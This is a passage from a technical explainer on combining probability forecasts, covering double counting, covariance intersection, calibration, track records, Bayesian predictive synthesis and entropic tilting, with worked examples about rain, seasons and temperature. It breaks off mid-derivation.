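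If people keep exchanging opinions, the error grows with every round. *State Estimation* (2026) describes the same problem in networks of robots and calls it circular reasoning. For bell curves, confidence is usually measured by precision, which is 1 divided by the variance, and the precisions of independent estimates add up. Suppose two robots each have an estimate with precision 1 and take turns sending it to each other, treating everything they receive as new. After the first message, the receiver has a precision of 2, which is correct. The next messages produce precisions of 3, 5, 8, 13 and 21, although the robots' combined data still supports a precision of only 2.

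To avoid double counting, the listener has to divide by everything the two sides share, including shared information that arrived after they formed their original priors:

p(y | all data) ∝ p(y | listener's data) × q(y) / p(y | shared data)

Here the listener and the forecaster share some data, and the rest of the listener's data must be independent of the rest of the forecaster's given y. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues, 2022) gives the version of the rule in which the two sides share only a prior, and shows that it is correct when observations are conditionally independent.

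Suppose a listener estimates tomorrow's temperature at 10 degrees with a precision of 4, and a forecaster estimates it at 10.2 degrees with a precision of 5. Both started from a flat prior, and the forecaster already has all the listener's data. Multiplying the two distributions would count the listener's data twice, giving a precision of 9 and a mean of 10.1. The forecaster's additional data have a precision of only 5 − 4 = 1, equivalent to one reading of 11 degrees with a standard deviation of 1. Adding that to the listener's estimate gives a precision of 5 and a mean of 10.2, which is the forecast itself. The correct standard deviation is therefore 0.45 degrees, not the 0.33 that multiplying would give. If the forecaster had only some of the listener's data, the right precision would be between 5 and 9.

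A second forecast based on the same data can still be informative if the forecasters might misread the data. Easwaran and colleagues consider two meteorologists who know that their shared data support either a 60% or a 40% chance of rain, but aren't sure which. Each is 75% confident that it is 60%, so each announces 55%. If they are equally likely to err and their errors are independent, their agreement raises the probability that the data support 60% to 90%, and the probability of rain to 58%. Treating their forecasts as independent evidence about rain would give 60%, as if it were almost certain that the data support that figure.

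### Allowing for unknown overlap

Often nobody knows how much data two forecasts share. Covariance intersection, a method from engineering, deals with this by averaging the precisions instead of adding them. For precisions τ₁ and τ₂ and a weight ω between 0 and 1, the combined precision is

τ = ω τ₁ + (1 − ω) τ₂

*Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023) states that this method guarantees the combined estimate won't understate its error if neither original estimate does, whatever the correlation between them. The method therefore protects against overlap but not against an overconfident forecaster.

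When covariance intersection combines estimates with precisions of 4 and 5, the resulting precision can't exceed 5. This is right if the forecaster has all the listener's data, but if their data are separate, it gives up almost half of the available precision. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives an example with two estimates, each with a variance of 1. If their errors are independent, combining them should reduce the variance to 0.5. If one is a copy of the other, the variance should stay at 1. Covariance intersection leaves it at 1 in both cases.

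For a single quantity, keeping the better estimate and ignoring the other always gives the most precise result. The method is more useful with several quantities. Suppose one forecaster has a precision of 5 for temperature and 1 for wind speed, and another has the reverse. Equal weights give a precision of 3 for both quantities. The two variances then sum to 0.67, compared with 1.2 for either forecaster alone and 0.33 if the forecasters were independent. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) suggests choosing ω to minimise this sum.

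Allowing for unknown correlations can make the combined estimate more cautious than necessary. In one example in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust Fusion and Kalman Filtering Under Unknown Correlations* (2016), the method's bound on the error is "very conservative". Partial knowledge of the overlap can reduce this excess caution. Split covariance intersection, discussed in *Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection* (2025), separates each error into a part known to be independent and a part that may be correlated. If two estimates each have a variance of 1, half of it from each part, the combined variance is 0.75. In *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion* (2024), Ajgl and Straka consider the theory mature for completely unknown correlation but still in progress for partial knowledge. They also imply that "common information", which many papers aim to deal with, is not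 clearly defined.

The same idea works for the probability of rain. Koliander and colleagues describe log-linear pooling, which raises each distribution to a power, multiplies the results and rescales. The powers add up to 1, and covariance intersection is the special case for bell curves. Two 70% forecasts combine to 70% whatever the powers are. This is right if the forecasts share all their data, but too low if they share none, in which case the correct answer was 89%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains the difference using log-odds, which are the sum of a prior and the strength of the evidence. Log-linear pooling averages the forecasters' evidence, but separate pieces of evidence should be added.

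A listener who suspects partial overlap can choose exponents between these extremes. Easwaran and colleagues suggest giving each of five people's opinions an exponent of 3/5 if together they seem to be worth three independent ones. For the two rain forecasts, the exponent should apply to q/π, not q, because only the evidence needs discounting. An exponent of 1/2 on each gives a probability of 0.70, 3/4 gives 0.81, and 1 gives 0.89. Easwaran and colleagues leave open whether any simple formula could set the exponents, so the listener has to judge the overlap some other way.

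### The forecaster who knows the season

The condition that the forecaster's data be independent of x, given y, often fails for forecasts of future events. Fingerprints on a weapon are an effect of who held it, but today's satellite image can't be an effect of tomorrow's rain, so a forecaster has to rely on things that precede the rain and make it more or less likely, such as the season.

In an extreme case, the listener knows that the forecaster has learned which season it is and has no other information about tomorrow. In the base model, the probability of rain is 0.6 in a wet season and 0.2 in a dry one, so if the forecaster announces a 60% chance of rain, the listener can be certain that the season is wet.

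Now suppose the listener treats the forecast as evidence about rain. The forecaster started at 40%, so dividing out the prior gives a ratio of (0.6/0.4) : (0.4/0.6), or 9 : 4. The weight of a wet season is 0.30 × 9 + 0.20 × 4 = 3.5, and that of a dry season is 0.10 × 9 + 0.40 × 4 = 2.5. The probability of a wet season is therefore 3.5/6 = 0.583, when it should be 1. The probability of rain is correct at 0.6, so checking it would not reveal the error. Jeffrey conditioning also gives 0.583, and distributional evidence, which Munk and colleagues recommend for statements about y given the actual x, gives 0.594.

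The listener can fix this by attaching the evidence to x. The listener infers the forecaster's belief about the season, divides it by the forecaster's prior for the season, and multiplies the base model by the result. In this example, the factor is 1 for a wet season and 0 for a dry one.

The repair also works if the forecaster has only a partial clue about the season. If they announce a 50% chance of rain, their probability of a wet season, w, must satisfy 0.6w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.5, so w is 0.75. Since the forecaster's prior for a wet season was 0.5, their evidence favours a wet season by 3 : 1, and the listener should also move to 0.75. Treating the forecast as evidence about rain would have given only 0.54.

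A forecaster who knows only about the season can never announce more than 60%. The 70% forecast must therefore come from someone with information about the day itself, who may or may not know the season as well. The same number could have arisen in very different ways:

| What the forecaster knows about the season | Further evidence for rain | Forecast | Correct P(wet season) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is wet | 14 : 9 | 70% | 1 |
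| Nothing | 3.5 : 1 | 70% | 0.625 |
| It is dry | 28 : 3 | 70% | 0 |

In the first and last rows, the further evidence is independent of the season given the weather. A listener can't tell from a forecast of y alone which case applies. Unless they know it some other way, they need a model of the forecaster.

Information about the day can also violate the condition. Suppose rain needs moist air, the air is moist on 75% of days in a wet season and 25% in a dry one, and it rains on 80% of moist days. This fits the base model, which gives rain a probability of 0.6 in a wet season and 0.2 in a dry one. A forecaster who measures moist air announces an 80% chance of rain. Treating the forecast as evidence about rain alone gives a wet season a probability of 0.67, but the correct answer is 0.75 because moist air is three times as common in wet seasons.

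If the forecaster measures dry air, they can be certain that it won't rain. A listener who treats that forecast as a hard observation of a day without rain gets a probability of 1/3 for a wet season, but the correct probability is 1/4. Dry air is stronger evidence of a dry season than one day without rain, since some days with moist air also stay dry. A modeller could avoid the error by adding a node for the moisture of the air and attaching the evidence there. Attaching the evidence to rain works well only if the weather almost completely determines what the forecaster measured.

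Easwaran and colleagues describe a similar problem with a coin that is either fair or lands heads two times out of three. Two people have separate evidence about which kind it is, and both give heads a probability of 0.6 on the next toss. Multiplying their odds gives 0.69, which is more than even the biased coin allows. Their evidence concerns the coin and not the toss, so they should combine their opinions about the coin. Each gives the biased coin a probability of 0.6. If both started at even odds, the combined probability that the coin is biased is 0.69, and the probability of heads is 0.615. (The paper prints 0.63, which doesn't follow from its formula.)

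### Likelihoods for merged outcomes

The season example is an instance of a more general problem. In the online post *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox*, Jaime Sevilla shows that a likelihood for merged outcomes depends on the listener's prior. Suppose an expert provides likelihoods of 2 for no rain, 1 for light rain and 4 for heavy rain. What is the likelihood of rain of any kind? It is the average

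λ(rain) = [p(light) × 1 + p(heavy) × 4] / [p(light) + p(heavy)]

This is 2.5 for a listener who thinks light and heavy rain are equally probable, so the evidence favours rain over no rain. It is 1.3 for a listener who thinks 90% of rain is light, so the same evidence counts against rain. The expert can't give one ratio for "rain" that is correct for both listeners.

Sevilla found this surprising because Bayes' rule seems to separate a subjective prior from an objective update, which is why researchers are often encouraged to publish likelihoods. A commenter on the post saw it as a warning against a common mistake rather than a paradox. The probability of the evidence given "light or heavy rain" depends on which of the two is more likely. Another commenter gave the example of a coin that may be fair, two-headed or two-tailed. Seeing heads is evidence against a fair coin if the two-tailed coin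 has already been ruled out, but it proves the coin is fair if the two-headed coin has been ruled out instead.

The commenters' reading seems right, but the practical difficulty remains. Sevilla suggests averaging the likelihoods with equal weights if nothing better is available, and admits that this loses information. If the merged outcomes have equal likelihoods, the weights don't matter and no information is lost.

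This is the requirement that the forecaster's data be independent of x given y. "Rain" merges two cells of the base model, rain in a wet season and rain in a dry one, and a single number for rain is enough if the data are equally likely in both. For the forecaster who learned that the season is wet, the likelihood is 1 in a wet season and 0 in a dry one. Averaging these using the base model's probabilities for the season given rain or no rain gives 0.75 for rain and 1/3 for no rain, which is the 9 : 4 ratio from before.

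The listener and forecaster agreed on the weights used in that average. If they disagree, even the probability of rain will be wrong. Suppose the listener already gives a wet season a probability of 0.8, and therefore gives rain a probability of 0.52. The listener then learns that the season is wet, so the probability of rain should be 0.6, but applying the ratio of 9 : 4 raises it to 0.71.

Merging can also hide what the forecaster's prior was. In an example from Easwaran and colleagues, Alice tells someone who has no idea when Bob's birthday is that it is either 8 or 9 April, with equal probability. If the listener considers only whether it is 8 April, Alice's 0.5 looks like a neutral report, and the listener's probability stays at 1/365. Multiplying the two people's probabilities for each of the 365 days gives the sensible answer of 0.5. Dividing Alice's 0.5 by a prior of 1/365 before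 updating also gives this answer, if both started with equal probabilities for every day.

One reader of Sevilla's post objected that a likelihood is the probability of some evidence given an outcome, whereas an expert's distribution over outcomes is a second forecast, so multiplying it by one's own forecast would be an odd way to pool opinions. Sevilla replied that the expert in the post reports only how far the evidence should move anyone's beliefs, not the expert's own beliefs about the outcomes. The reader accepted the calculation on the assumption that the listener and the expert agree on how probable the evidence is under each outcome.

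Some experts report likelihoods, as Pearl's fingerprint examiner does, while others report beliefs, as a weather service does. Dividing a reported belief by π turns it into a likelihood, if the listener accepts the forecaster's reading of the data.

### Multiply or defer?

People multiplied probabilities in this way long before the term "virtual evidence" existed. Easwaran and colleagues trace the formula for two opinions about a single event to an 1857 article by George Boole. The simplest version, which they call Upco ("updating on the credences of others"), multiplies the listener's odds by the forecaster's. This is the same as using the stated forecast q directly as the virtual likelihood.

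*Combining Expert Judgments* proves that a decision maker should multiply a calibrated expert's distribution by their own prior and rescale. Bordley (1982), in *A Multiplicative Formula for Aggregating Probability Assessments*, derived a multiplicative formula from axioms. Genest and Schervish (1985), in *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating*, obtained a similar one by assuming that the experts are independent given the event and given its complement. *Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities* objects that the multiplicative rule does not allow for dependence between the decision maker's assessment and the expert's. The rule was meant to spare decision makers from specifying a likelihood for the expert's report, but calibrating the expert properly requires the same work.

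Easwaran and colleagues accept that full conditioning on the report is the correct standard, and offer Upco as a shortcut. It matches full conditioning if the probability of hearing a forecast q is proportional to q when it will rain and to 1 − q when it won't, apart from any factor common to both. Their main argument for multiplying is that agreement can be evidence. If two doctors independently become 97% and 96% confident in a treatment, each has reason to become more confident than either was. Upco gives 99.9%, while an average would be between 96% and 97%.

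But people often respond to a weather forecast by adopting it. In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), the philosopher Adam Elga says that if his local forecaster gives rain a probability of 60%, so does he. He calls someone he treats this way an expert, adapting a term from Haim Gaifman. On this view, the listener's own 40% should have no effect on the result, but multiplying the forecast by the listener's probabilities always includes it.

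The two approaches agree once the listener divides by the right prior. Easwaran and colleagues show that if the break-even point is the listener's own probability, p cancels:

p × (q/p) = q

This suits a listener and a forecaster who pool everything they know, after which only the forecaster collects more data.

A listener who adopts the forecast discards any evidence that the forecaster lacks. Elga therefore distinguishes experts from gurus. Treating an adviser as a guru means believing what she would believe if she also had your extra evidence. Suppose both start at 40% for rain, an image takes the forecaster to 70%, and the listener has separately seen an evening sky that favours rain by 3 : 2. If the forecaster had also seen the sky, her odds would have risen from 7 : 3 to 7 : 2, a probability of 0.78. The listener can get the same result by starting from their own 50%, which already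 includes the sky, and multiplying those even odds by the 3.5 : 1 from her image. Multiplying by the forecast with the shared prior divided out therefore treats the forecaster as a guru, if the sky and the image are independent given the weather.

Deferring to two experts at once is harder. *Updating on the evidence of others* reports a proof by Philip Dawid and colleagues that adopting either expert's forecast when hearing it alone, and splitting the difference when they disagree, is consistent only for someone who is certain that the experts will never disagree. Multiplication doesn't have this problem. In an example from Easwaran and colleagues, a listener at 70% hears 80% from each of two experts who collected separate data after sharing what they knew. The listener should move to 80% after hearing one of them and to 87% after hearing both.

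Adopting an expert's exact number is a strong form of trust. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) discusses Total Trust, a principle from Kevin Dorst and colleagues. Under this principle, a listener who learns that the forecaster's estimate of a quantity is at least some value should also have an estimate of at least that value. Dorst and colleagues linked this principle to expected accuracy. A listener has Total Trust in a forecaster if the listener expects the forecaster to be at least as accurate as the listener under every scoring rule that rewards honest estimates.

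A trustworthy forecast of rain doesn't always lead to the right conclusion about the season. The forecaster who has learned that the season is wet is an expert on tomorrow's rain, so the listener is right to adopt her 60%. But updating the base model to match it gives too low a probability of a wet season. A listener who wants to know about the season should also ask for her probability that it is wet.

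## How can a fallible forecaster's report be modelled as data?

Dividing a forecast by the forecaster's prior recovers the evidence only if the forecaster used the data correctly. A listener who doubts this can treat the forecaster's report, r, as a hard observation and apply Bayes' rule to it:

p(y | r) ∝ p(r | y) p(y)

The main task is to specify p(r | y), the probability of hearing this report before a rainy day and before a dry one. This probability depends on how good the forecaster is, which can't be determined from the 70% figure alone.

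### Track records

Suppose the listener has a record of 1,000 days, of which 400 were rainy, and the forecaster always announced a 10%, 40% or 70% chance of rain. The last two columns apply to a listener who starts from the base model, in which the probability of rain is 0.4.

| Forecast | Days | Rainy days | Likelihood ratio for rain | New P(rain) | New P(wet season) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.4375 |
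| 40% | 600 | 240 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 200 | 110 | 1.83 | 0.55 | 0.5625 |

The forecaster said "70%" before 110 of the 400 rainy days (27.5%) and 90 of the 600 dry days (15%). The ratio of these percentages is 1.83. A quicker way to get it is to divide the odds of rain on days with this forecast, 55:45, by the odds on all days, 40:60.

A listener with separate evidence can use the same ratio. If the evening sky has already raised their probability of rain to 50%, a forecast of 70% raises it further to 65%, provided the sky and the report are independent given the weather.

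The reliability of the ratio depends on the size and relevance of the record. It rained on 55% of the 200 days with a 70% forecast, and chance could easily move this figure by 7 percentage points either way. With only 20 such days, the margin would be about 22 points, and the ratio could plausibly be between 0.7 and 5. The record also has to come from similar conditions, since a forecaster who does well in a rainy region may do badly in a desert.

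If the record includes the season, the listener can estimate p(r | x, y) instead of p(r | y). This handles the forecaster who knows only the season, whose "60%" has probability 1 in a wet season and 0 in a dry one, whatever the weather.

### What calibration adds

A forecaster is calibrated if events they give a probability of 70% happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability they announce. The forecaster in the table is not calibrated. Their forecasts are overconfident, because they are twice as far from the base rate of 40% as the actual frequencies are.

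If the forecaster had been calibrated, it would have rained on 140 of the 200 days with a 70% forecast. The probability of that report would then have been 140/400 = 0.35 before a rainy day and 60/600 = 0.10 before a dry one. The ratio is 3.5, which gives a listener who starts with a 40% probability of rain the same result as Jeffrey conditioning. A calibrated record is therefore a good reason for a listener to adopt a forecast if their own probability is the base rate and they have no further evidence.

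A listener who has the forecaster's track record doesn't need to know the forecaster's prior. The calculation uses the base rate instead, which the listener can get by counting outcomes in the record.

Calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. Someone who says "40%" every day is perfectly calibrated here, but the report is equally probable before rainy and dry days, so its likelihood ratio is 1.

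### Forecasters as faulty instruments

Forecasts of a continuous quantity rarely repeat exactly, so the listener can't count past cases of the same forecast and needs a model of the forecaster's errors. Suppose the base model gives tomorrow's temperature a mean of 10 degrees and a standard deviation of 5, and a forecaster announces 16 ± 1. Past forecasts have been 2 degrees too warm on average, and their errors have a standard deviation of 3. The listener should treat the report as a reading of 14 with an error of 3, which gives a new mean of 12.9. Taking the forecast at face value as a virtual likelihood would give 15.8.

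Hartley and French (2020), in *A Bayesian method for calibration and aggregation of expert judgement*, call the likelihood of the experts' statements the key difficulty of the Bayesian approach. Early models ignored how well calibrated the experts were, and often produced very narrow, overconfident results. The most widely used alternative, Roger Cooke's Classical model, averages the experts' distributions, weighting each by how well the expert answered test questions. A forecaster who is always exactly 2 degrees too warm would get little weight, whereas a Bayesian could subtract the 2 degrees and get an almost perfect forecast.

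*Calibrating Expert Assessments Using Hierarchical Gaussian Process Models* (Perälä, Vanhatalo and Chrysafi, 2020) applies the Bayesian idea to experts' estimates of a fish stock's current biomass as a share of its unfished biomass. It treats experts as "faulty or uncalibrated measurement devices". Experts tend to overestimate depleted stocks and underestimate healthy ones, so the model lets their bias vary with the true value. It estimates a curve for each expert's bias from past cases in which the answer is known. Some versions also multiply the expert's stated precision by a reliability parameter, where a value below 1 means that the expert is overconfident.

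They tested the model on six experts and 20 stocks, predicting each stock from the experts' record on the other 19. The score was the logarithm of the probability density at the true value, so a uniform distribution, which represents knowing nothing, scores zero. No expert's own distributions scored above zero on average, and the experts' 90% intervals contained the true value in 35% to 100% of cases. The best version of the model scored 0.17, and its 90% intervals contained the true value in 80% of cases. A simple average of the experts' distributions scored 0.03.

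A score of 0.17 means that the density at the true value was typically only 1.18 times that of the uniform distribution. Perälä and colleagues attribute this modest gain to complete failures on one or two stocks. The best version ignored the experts' stated uncertainty and inferred their accuracy from the record. But some other versions improved when they included stated uncertainty, so the experiment doesn't settle whether it is worth using. Known answers were also scarce, since the "true" value for 18 of the 20 stocks was itself an estimate from a model with more data.

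### Forecasts without a track record

No forecaster has a record of successes and failures for an event such as nuclear war, but a listener can still model a forecaster's report. A short program in NumPyro, a Python library for probabilistic programs, models an expert's forecast of war within 100 years. It draws an annual probability of war from a prior, simulates 1,000 years and computes the share of centuries that contain a war. (The code counts only centuries with at least two wars, which is presumably a slip.) It then treats the expert's forecast as an observed draw from a beta distribution, a distribution over numbers between 0 and 1, centred on that share. A higher value of the distribution's concentration parameter means the forecast scatters less.

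The choice of concentration can determine the conclusion. Suppose the annual probability is either 0.1% or 1%, which makes the probability of war within a century 9.5% or 63%, and the expert says 30%. With a concentration of 10, the expert's typical error is 9 to 15 percentage points, and the forecast favours the lower rate by 1.8 to 1. With a concentration of 100, the typical error is 3 to 5 points, and the forecast favours the lower rate by about 55,000 to 1. A forecast of 30% is then almost impossible under either rate, so the ratio depends on the exact shape of the beta distribution far from its centre. Such a large ratio is a reason to suspect that the model allows for too little error.

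### Specifying only the average report

Few listeners can say how probable every possible report is under every outcome. Genest and Schervish asked how much a listener can conclude after specifying much less. In their setting, the listener has a probability p for an event and expects the forecaster's report to average μ, but says nothing else about how the reports are distributed. They require the updating rule to be consistent, which means that the listener's expected new probability must equal p. Masuda and Irie (2024), in *On the Proofs of the Predictive Synthesis Formula*, explain that this has to hold for every distribution of reports with mean μ. The rule must then be a straight line:

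new p = p + b(r − μ)

where b is a constant that the listener chooses.

To see why, suppose p and μ are both 0.4. If the forecaster says 10% half the time and 70% half the time, the two new probabilities must average 0.4. If the forecaster says 10% two thirds of the time and 100% one third of the time, the weighted average must also be 0.4. On a graph of new probability against report, each pair must therefore lie on a straight line through (0.4, 0.4). Both pairs include the 10% report, so they lie on the same line, and the same reasoning puts all other possible reports on it too.

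The listener adopts the forecast when b = 1 and ignores it when b = 0. The overconfident forecaster in the table corresponds to b = 0.5, since a report of 70% leads to 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55.

The forecaster's event needn't be the one the listener cares about. For a report r about rain, an equivalent form of the rule for the season is

new P(wet) = r × P(wet | report of 100%) + (1 − r) × P(wet | report of 0%)

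If the listener would treat a report of 100% as an observation of rain and a report of 0% as an observation of a dry day, the two conditional probabilities are 0.75 and 1/3. The rule is then Jeffrey conditioning, and a 70% forecast gives 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.625.

With several forecasters, the rule adds a term for each:

new p = p + b₁(r₁ − μ₁) + b₂(r₂ − μ₂) + ...

This is a linear opinion pool, a weighted average of the listener's probability and the forecasters' reports plus a constant. It limits how far agreement between forecasters can move the listener. Suppose the listener's probability is 40% and two forecasters' reports also average 40% each. If both forecasters said 100%, the new probability would be 0.4 + 0.6(b₁ + b₂). A probability can't exceed 1, so the weights b₁ and b₂ can't add up to more than 1. Two forecasts of 70% can therefore never take the listener above 70%.

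Genest and Schervish's product formula, by contrast, assumes that the forecasters are conditionally independent, so two calibrated forecasts of 70% give the listener a probability of 89%. The two results are compatible because a listener who specifies only the average reports hasn't ruled out that one forecaster copies the other.

### Bayesian predictive synthesis

Forecasters of inflation or temperature usually report whole distributions. Bayesian predictive synthesis extends the linear result to this case. Mike West and Jane Crosse developed the theory in 1992, and McAlinn and West (2017), in *Dynamic Bayesian Predictive Synthesis in Time Series Forecasting*, turned it into a method for forecasts that arrive repeatedly. If J forecasters report the distributions q₁ to q_J, the listener's new distribution is

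p(y | q₁, ..., q_J) = ∫ α(y | z₁, ..., z_J) q₁(z₁) ... q_J(z_J) dz₁ ... dz_J

The variables z₁ to z_J are called latent agent states. (The original papers write them as x, which here stands for the season.) Each z is a value that a forecaster might have named with complete certainty. The synthesis function α is what the listener would believe about y after hearing those certain predictions. To sample from the new distribution, one draws a z from each forecast and then draws y from α.

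Suppose the listener's distribution for tomorrow's temperature again has a mean of 10 degrees and a standard deviation of 5. The listener expects the forecaster to be 2 degrees too warm on average, so a synthesis function α might give y a mean of 10 + 0.8(z − 12) and a standard deviation of 3. If the forecaster announces 16 ± 2, the new mean is 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 13.2. The new variance is 3² + 0.8² × 2² = 11.6, so the standard deviation is 3.4. The function α corrects the bias and adds the listener's uncertainty about the forecaster to the forecaster's own uncertainty.

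With two such forecasters, the weights also depend on the correlation between their states. At a correlation of 0.6, each forecaster gets a weight of 0.5, and two forecasts of 16 give a mean of 14. At a correlation of 0.8, each weight falls to 0.44 and the mean falls to 13.6, because the second forecast adds less information.

A listener can use a forecast of one quantity to predict another. *Bayesian Predictive Synthesis* (Johnson and West, 2018) gives the example of using a forecast of a company's quarterly earnings to predict its share price. Similarly, a listener can use a rain forecast to learn about the season.

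Johnson and West point out that the formula follows Jeffrey's rule "rather than a full Bayesian model". Before hearing the forecasts, the listener has an expectation m(z) of what the forecasters will report, and averaging α over m must give the listener's prior for y. After hearing them, the listener replaces m with the reported distributions, which become the new marginal of z, and leaves α unchanged, as the rigidity condition requires.

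So Bayesian predictive synthesis is more like Jeffrey conditioning than its name suggests. It never uses the probability of a report given the outcome. McAlinn and West claim only that some full Bayesian models lead to the formula, and the listener doesn't have to specify one. The advantage over simply adopting a forecast comes from α, which the listener can estimate from past forecasts and outcomes.

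Masuda and Irie found that the proof of the general formula was missing. Earlier work had covered either one forecaster reporting on many events or many forecasters reporting on one event, but not many forecasters reporting on many events. They give two proofs, one that adds forecasters one at a time and one that starts from a case with independent reports. They stress that multiplying the distributions inside the integral doesn't mean the listener considers the forecasters independent.

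Their proofs start from the linear rule above, in which each forecaster contributes a separate term. This restricts α so that, when every forecaster is certain, the listener's probability for any event must also be a sum of separate terms, one for each forecaster. The two-forecaster temperature model doesn't have this form, and neither do the regressions that McAlinn and West use. Those regressions need the different starting point in McAlinn and West's paper, where the listener specifies the expected product of the forecasters' distributions.

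### Forecasters who come and go

Participants in forecaster surveys often skip rounds. If an institution averages whatever forecasts arrive, its combined forecast can change merely because a pessimist didn't respond. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (Johnson, Luciani and colleagues, 2026) keeps every forecaster's latent state in the model and treats a missing forecast as an unobserved value. When one forecaster drops out, the others take over part of the weight, according to how well their states predict the missing forecaster's. In the temperature example with a correlation of 0.6, the remaining forecaster's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.8, the weight that forecaster would have had alone.

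They tested the method on the European Central Bank's survey of forecasts for inflation one year ahead, using 16 of the more than 130 forecasters who have taken part, all of whom had responded often. They used the first 42 of 99 quarters to start the model and the remaining 57 to test it. The method's typical error was 7% to 8% smaller than that of a simple average of the available forecasts. Its total log density was 32 to 33 higher, so in an average quarter it gave actual inflation about 1.8 times the density that the simple average did.

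Most of the method's advantage came during the pandemic and the inflation surge that followed, and its advantage sometimes shrank in the middle of the period. The results therefore depend heavily on one unusual episode. They also depend on the assumed correlation between the forecasters' states, which was 0.99 in the main results. With a correlation of zero, the typical error was 13% to 16% larger than the simple average's, although the gain in log density was still about 30.

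Another version of the method mixes the forecast with a baseline distribution. In its simplest form, the listener believes the forecast with some probability and otherwise falls back on the baseline. If the forecast gives a 70% chance of rain, the baseline is 40%, and the listener believes the forecast with probability 0.5, the combined probability of rain is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55. Johnson and West let the weights vary with the predicted value, so that one forecaster can count more for low values and another for high ones. In *Outcome-dependent density combination by mixture Bayesian predictive synthesis*, Matano and Irie (2026) show that the bell-shaped weights in that model can become almost constant when estimated from data. They propose weights that depend on how each forecaster's score compares with the others' scores. These weights gave the best average results on an expert's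 forecasts of revenue at two cinemas, but the tests covered only 26 film programmes at one cinema and 21 at the other.

### When a forecaster turns out to be unreliable

Suppose a listener hears a 70% forecast, raises the probability of rain from 40% to 70%, and then learns that the forecaster was looking at last week's satellite image by mistake. The probability should return to 40%, but it stays at 70% if the listener used only a likelihood ratio for rain.

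Konek illustrates this problem in *The Art of Learning* with an example about a heart attack. Whether you have spent the last hour leaning on your elbow is normally irrelevant to whether you are about to have one. But if your arm starts to tingle and you become alarmed, the leaning becomes highly relevant because it explains the tingling. Philosophers call such a fact an undercutting defeater because it removes the tingling's support for a heart attack without itself being evidence against one.

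Jeffrey conditioning can't produce this change. Let L be the statement that the forecaster used the wrong image. In the base model, L is independent of rain, so it has the same probability given rain as given no rain. Jeffrey conditioning on rain is rigid, meaning that it leaves both of these conditional probabilities unchanged, so L remains irrelevant to rain. Virtual evidence for rain is rigid too. If L has a probability of 0.1, its joint probabilities with rain and no rain start at 0.04 and 0.06. A likelihood ratio of 3.5 : 1 changes their proportions to 0.14 : 0.06, so the probability of rain given L is 70%.

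Konek attributes this objection to Jonathan Weisberg, and a related one to David Christensen. Both start from holism, the view that the effect of any evidence depends on a person's background beliefs. Christensen objects that Jeffrey's rule takes the new probabilities as given and doesn't cover how background beliefs should shape them. Jeffrey accepted this limit. He thought people learn to turn experience into sensible probabilities through training in their field, and that a general theory of rational belief needn't describe that skill. Weisberg's objection is harder to dismiss because it concerns what happens after the update. Konek concludes that Jeffrey's rule is almost never appropriate, since almost any experience could turn out to be misleading.

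A listener can reply by adding the forecaster's reliability to the model as a variable. The report then depends on both the weather and the reliability:

| Forecaster | P("70%") before a rainy day | P("70%") before a dry day |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Unreliable | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The first row describes the earlier calibrated forecaster, and the second describes one whose reports are independent of the weather. If the listener is 90% sure that the forecaster is reliable, the report has a probability of 0.335 before a rainy day and 0.11 before a dry one. The ratio is about 3, so the probability of rain rises to 67% and the probability of a wet season to 61%.

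Reliability and rain were independent before the report, but they are now dependent because the report is an effect of both. If the listener learns that the forecaster used the wrong image, the probability of rain falls to 40% and the probability of a wet season to 50%. If the listener learns that the forecaster was reliable, these probabilities rise to 70% and 62.5%. The weather also changes the probability that the forecaster was reliable, which rises from 90% to 94% after a rainy day and falls to 82% after a dry one.

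This update is still virtual evidence, but about weather and reliability together. The same approach worked for the cloth seen by candlelight, where the evidence had to be about both the colour and the candle. The objection therefore applies only when a likelihood ratio is attached to too few variables. Konek proposes a different updating rule, but shows that it is equivalent to a restricted form of superconditioning, which means conditioning on an event in a larger probability space.

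Treating the report as data requires a larger model. A single likelihood ratio is enough to update on one report about rain. But suppose the forecaster can announce any multiple of 10%, and may be reliable, biased or guessing. A full model then needs 60 separate probabilities, 10 for each of the six combinations of weather and reliability, because the probabilities of the 11 possible reports must sum to 1. If several forecasters use the same satellite, the model also needs a shared reliability variable, because one fault would make all their reports unreliable.

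No finite model includes every way a forecast might mislead. A general variable for whether the report is unrelated to the weather covers many of them, including the wrong image and a broken instrument. It doesn't cover a forecaster who adds 20 percentage points to every forecast, because the listener should correct that report rather than discard it. The news that discredits the forecaster may also be unreliable, and allowing for this requires another variable.

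A listener who doesn't want to build such a model can keep a list of the ratios they have used. If a forecast that counted as 3.5 : 1 later proves worthless, dividing the odds by 3.5 removes its effect, even if other independent evidence about rain has arrived since. But the listener has to decide outside the model that the forecast was worthless, and has to choose a new ratio if it is only partly discredited.

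## What if the forecast gives only a mean, a range or a few quantiles?

A weather service may announce only that tomorrow will reach about 14 degrees, without giving the chances of 10 or 18 degrees. Jeffrey conditioning and virtual evidence both need a number for every value of y, so the listener has to fill in the missing numbers. Economic forecasts often have the same gap. *Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk* (Adrian, Giannone and colleagues, 2025) notes that policy institutions usually publish uncertainty only for their main forecast and give alternative scenarios as single figures.

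### Entropic tilting

Entropic tilting uses the base model to fill in what the forecast leaves out. Among all distributions that match the forecast, it picks the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base model, which Jeffrey's rule also minimises. Robertson, Tallman and Whiteman (2002) brought entropic tilting into economic forecasting in *Forecasting Using Relative Entropy*.

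The forecaster's statement has to fix the average of some function g(y) at a value m. For a stated mean, g(y) is y itself. For a stated probability, g(y) is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. To find the closest distribution f, one minimises the divergence with a Lagrange multiplier τ for the stated average and another, κ, for the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1. At the minimum, every value of y satisfies

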